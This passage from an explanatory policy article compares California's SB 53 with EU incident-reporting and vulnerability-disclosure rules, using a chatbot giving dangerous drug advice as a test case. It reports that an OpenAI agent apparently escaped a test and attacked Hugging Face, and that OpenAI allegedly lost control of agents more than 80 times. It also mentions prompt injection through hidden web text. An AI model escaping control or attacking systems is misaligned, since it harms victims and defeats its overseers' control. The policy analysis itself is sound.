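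KQED reported that Hugging Face, an outsider, detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI, the developer, linked the attack to its own testing. Hugging Face could have sent Cal OES a public report, but a victim usually can't tell whether an attacker is a person, a criminal's AI agent or a frontier model that has escaped a test. Hugging Face would therefore have struggled to explain why the attack qualified, and Cal OES would not have had to read the explanation.

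On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI asked for stronger rules on 21 August. It wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

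In November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents under the state's law against unfair and unlawful business practices. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state alleges OpenAI officials admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. No court has yet tested these claims. If the number is right, the public and the state knew little about most of these incidents, partly because the reporting threshold is narrow.

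Two days after the lawsuit, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) set out recommendations that include wider incident reporting, independent testing and a state power to order an emergency shutdown. Newsom had vetoed a broader safety bill two years earlier. Its sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, who also wrote SB 53, thinks the veto was a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The new recommendations would require more from companies, but it is unclear whether they would require Cal OES to read reports from the public.

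### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a lower threshold for harm. Its strictest rules on general-purpose AI cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. Providers of such models must track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since August 2026.

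An incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly causes a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious damage to property or the environment, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights also counts, so some cases of discrimination could qualify. One seriously injured person is enough, whereas the injury threshold in California's catastrophic-risk test is more than 50 people.

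The Act doesn't require model providers to open a channel for outsiders. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the Commission published in July 2025 to help providers comply, comes closer. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to look for serious incidents in news stories, police reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They also agree to make it easier for users and other third parties to report relevant information to the company or the authorities. The Code lists anonymous reporting channels and bug bounties among the ways to monitor a model after release, but signatories can choose other methods.

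The Code also turns "without undue delay" into deadlines. A signatory has two days to make a first report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health. The five-day category includes cyberattacks involving the company's model, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face would fit it more easily than it would fit any of California's four categories.

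Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains the reporting commitments. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Companies that don't sign must still report serious incidents, but they can show that they comply in another way.

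Anyone who has grounds to believe that a company has broken the Act's rules can also complain to a national market surveillance authority, which must take the complaint into account. China's ethics rules contain a similar right to complain. However, a flaw may be dangerous without breaking any rule in the Act. The Act has detailed safety requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but an ordinary chatbot is not normally one of them. Most of those requirements were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027.

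### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to requiring companies to receive outside reports, though only for security flaws. From 11 December 2027, anyone who sells a product with digital elements in the EU must have and enforce a policy on coordinated disclosure, and provide an address for reporting vulnerabilities. They must also give users a single point of contact that doesn't rely only on automated tools such as chatbots.

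These rules would have helped the Wiz researchers who had to guess whom to email about DeepSeek's open database, if the database supported a product the law covers. They would also close much of the gap that Piao and colleagues found among AI vendors, at least for companies selling in Europe. The law doesn't set a deadline for answering researchers, but a company that ignored reports would have trouble showing that it enforced its policy.

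One part of the law has applied since 11 September 2026. After learning that someone is exploiting a vulnerability in their product, makers have 24 hours to warn the EU's cybersecurity agency (ENISA) and a national response team, and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The first two deadlines also apply to severe security incidents. The rules cover products already on the market.

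Whether the law covers an AI service depends on how the company supplies it. A chatbot app installed on a phone is a product with digital elements. The company's remote servers are part of that product if it designed them and the app needs them to work. A chatbot available only through a website is probably outside the law, even if it uses the same model and has the same flaw. Other EU cybersecurity rules cover many cloud services, but they regulate the provider's security more than its handling of outside reports.

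Outsiders can also report vulnerabilities through a public route that does not depend on the company. The EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, known as NIS 2, requires each member state to name a response team to coordinate disclosure and to let people report vulnerabilities to that team, anonymously if they wish. The team must follow up on these reports, whereas California leaves the office free to ignore reports from the public.

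### Dangerous medical advice under each law

Suppose an outside tester finds that a popular chatbot recommends ibuprofen for back pain to people who say they take warfarin, a blood thinner. The combination can cause serious bleeding. The chatbot makes the mistake in 40 of 50 trials, but the tester knows of nobody who has followed the advice. The developer is large enough to fall under SB 53 and the AI Act's strictest rules, and it has signed the Code.

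| Law or code | Who has to listen to the tester? | Must the company notify the authorities? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Cal OES must provide a form but need not read the report; the developer must provide a contact route | No |
| AI Act | A national authority must consider a complaint, but only about a suspected breach of the Act | No |
| Code of Practice | The company has agreed to make reporting easier, but for information about serious incidents | No |
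| Cyber Resilience Act | Nobody, because the flaw is not a security vulnerability | No |

The tester can send the report to several places, but none of these laws clearly requires anyone to investigate it. A company that advertised its chatbot for diagnosing or treating patients would also fall under medical device law, which has its own rules on complaints and safety monitoring.

If a user then took ibuprofen on the chatbot's advice and was hospitalized with internal bleeding, EU rules would now require the provider to report serious harm to health. Under the Code, it would have 15 days to report after learning of the chatbot's involvement. The tester's earlier results could help establish that involvement, so the company has good reason to keep reports even when it isn't required to act on them.

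Even if the user had died, California would not require the developer to report it, because nobody had stolen the model's weights and the developer had not lost control of the model. A hundred deaths would probably make no difference, because ordinary bad advice is neither help with a weapon nor an autonomous crime. SB 53 sets a high threshold for the number of victims and also excludes many ways a chatbot could harm people.

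The Cyber Resilience Act could apply if the tester found that hidden text on a web page could make the chatbot's phone app give other people the dangerous advice, because such a prompt injection could count as a vulnerability. The company would have to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers were using it. From December 2027 it would also need a disclosure policy and an address where the tester could send the report. The tester therefore has a much stronger right to have the report considered when there is an attacker, even though the danger to the patient is the same without one.

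### Cost and overlapping rules

Companies object that they may have to report one event several times. If an attacker used a flaw in a chatbot app to steal users' medical details, a company might have to report it under the Cyber Resilience Act and EU data protection law, and under the AI Act if serious harm followed. Each law has its own definitions, deadlines and recipients. LawAI notes that New York and Illinois have also passed laws that require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents.

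Lawmakers have partly answered this objection. Cal OES may accept compliance with a federal reporting rule instead of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports under several EU laws. A shared form would save work, though companies would still have to decide which laws an incident falls under.

Some companies would prefer one national law in the United States. President Donald Trump signed an order in December 2025 telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The order did not cancel SB 53. That would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, wants Congress to pass mandatory safety standards in early 2027, according to The Next Web. Overriding the state laws before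 such standards pass would leave developers with fewer duties. A national law would help outsiders only if it gave them somewhere to report flaws.

Cost is the other main objection. OpenAI said its stronger safeguards for training and testing had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, a technology executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that competitors might find such costs harder to absorb, so stricter rules could protect OpenAI's lead. But OpenAI was describing the cost of securing its models, and reading and answering reports costs far less. The heaviest duties in SB 53 and the AI Act also fall on developers of very large models, who can generally afford a few staff to handle reports. The Cyber Resilience Act reaches many smaller firms, but it spares the smallest from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline.

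A more general argument against detailed rules is that AI changes too quickly for them. *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for this reason. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) similarly presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Gathering evidence is also a reason for Cal OES to read reports from outsiders, because if it reviews only developers' reports, its evidence will come mostly from the companies it is supposed to check.

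The office has reason to want some discretion, because a public form for a widely used technology could attract thousands of complaints about ordinary mistakes, as the judges at DEF CON found on a smaller scale. Singer and colleagues list how to triage incident information among the decisions California still has to make. The state could require staff to read every public report briefly but investigate only those with good evidence or signs of serious danger. It could also have them count the rest by subject, so that they would notice if 500 people complained about the same medical advice.
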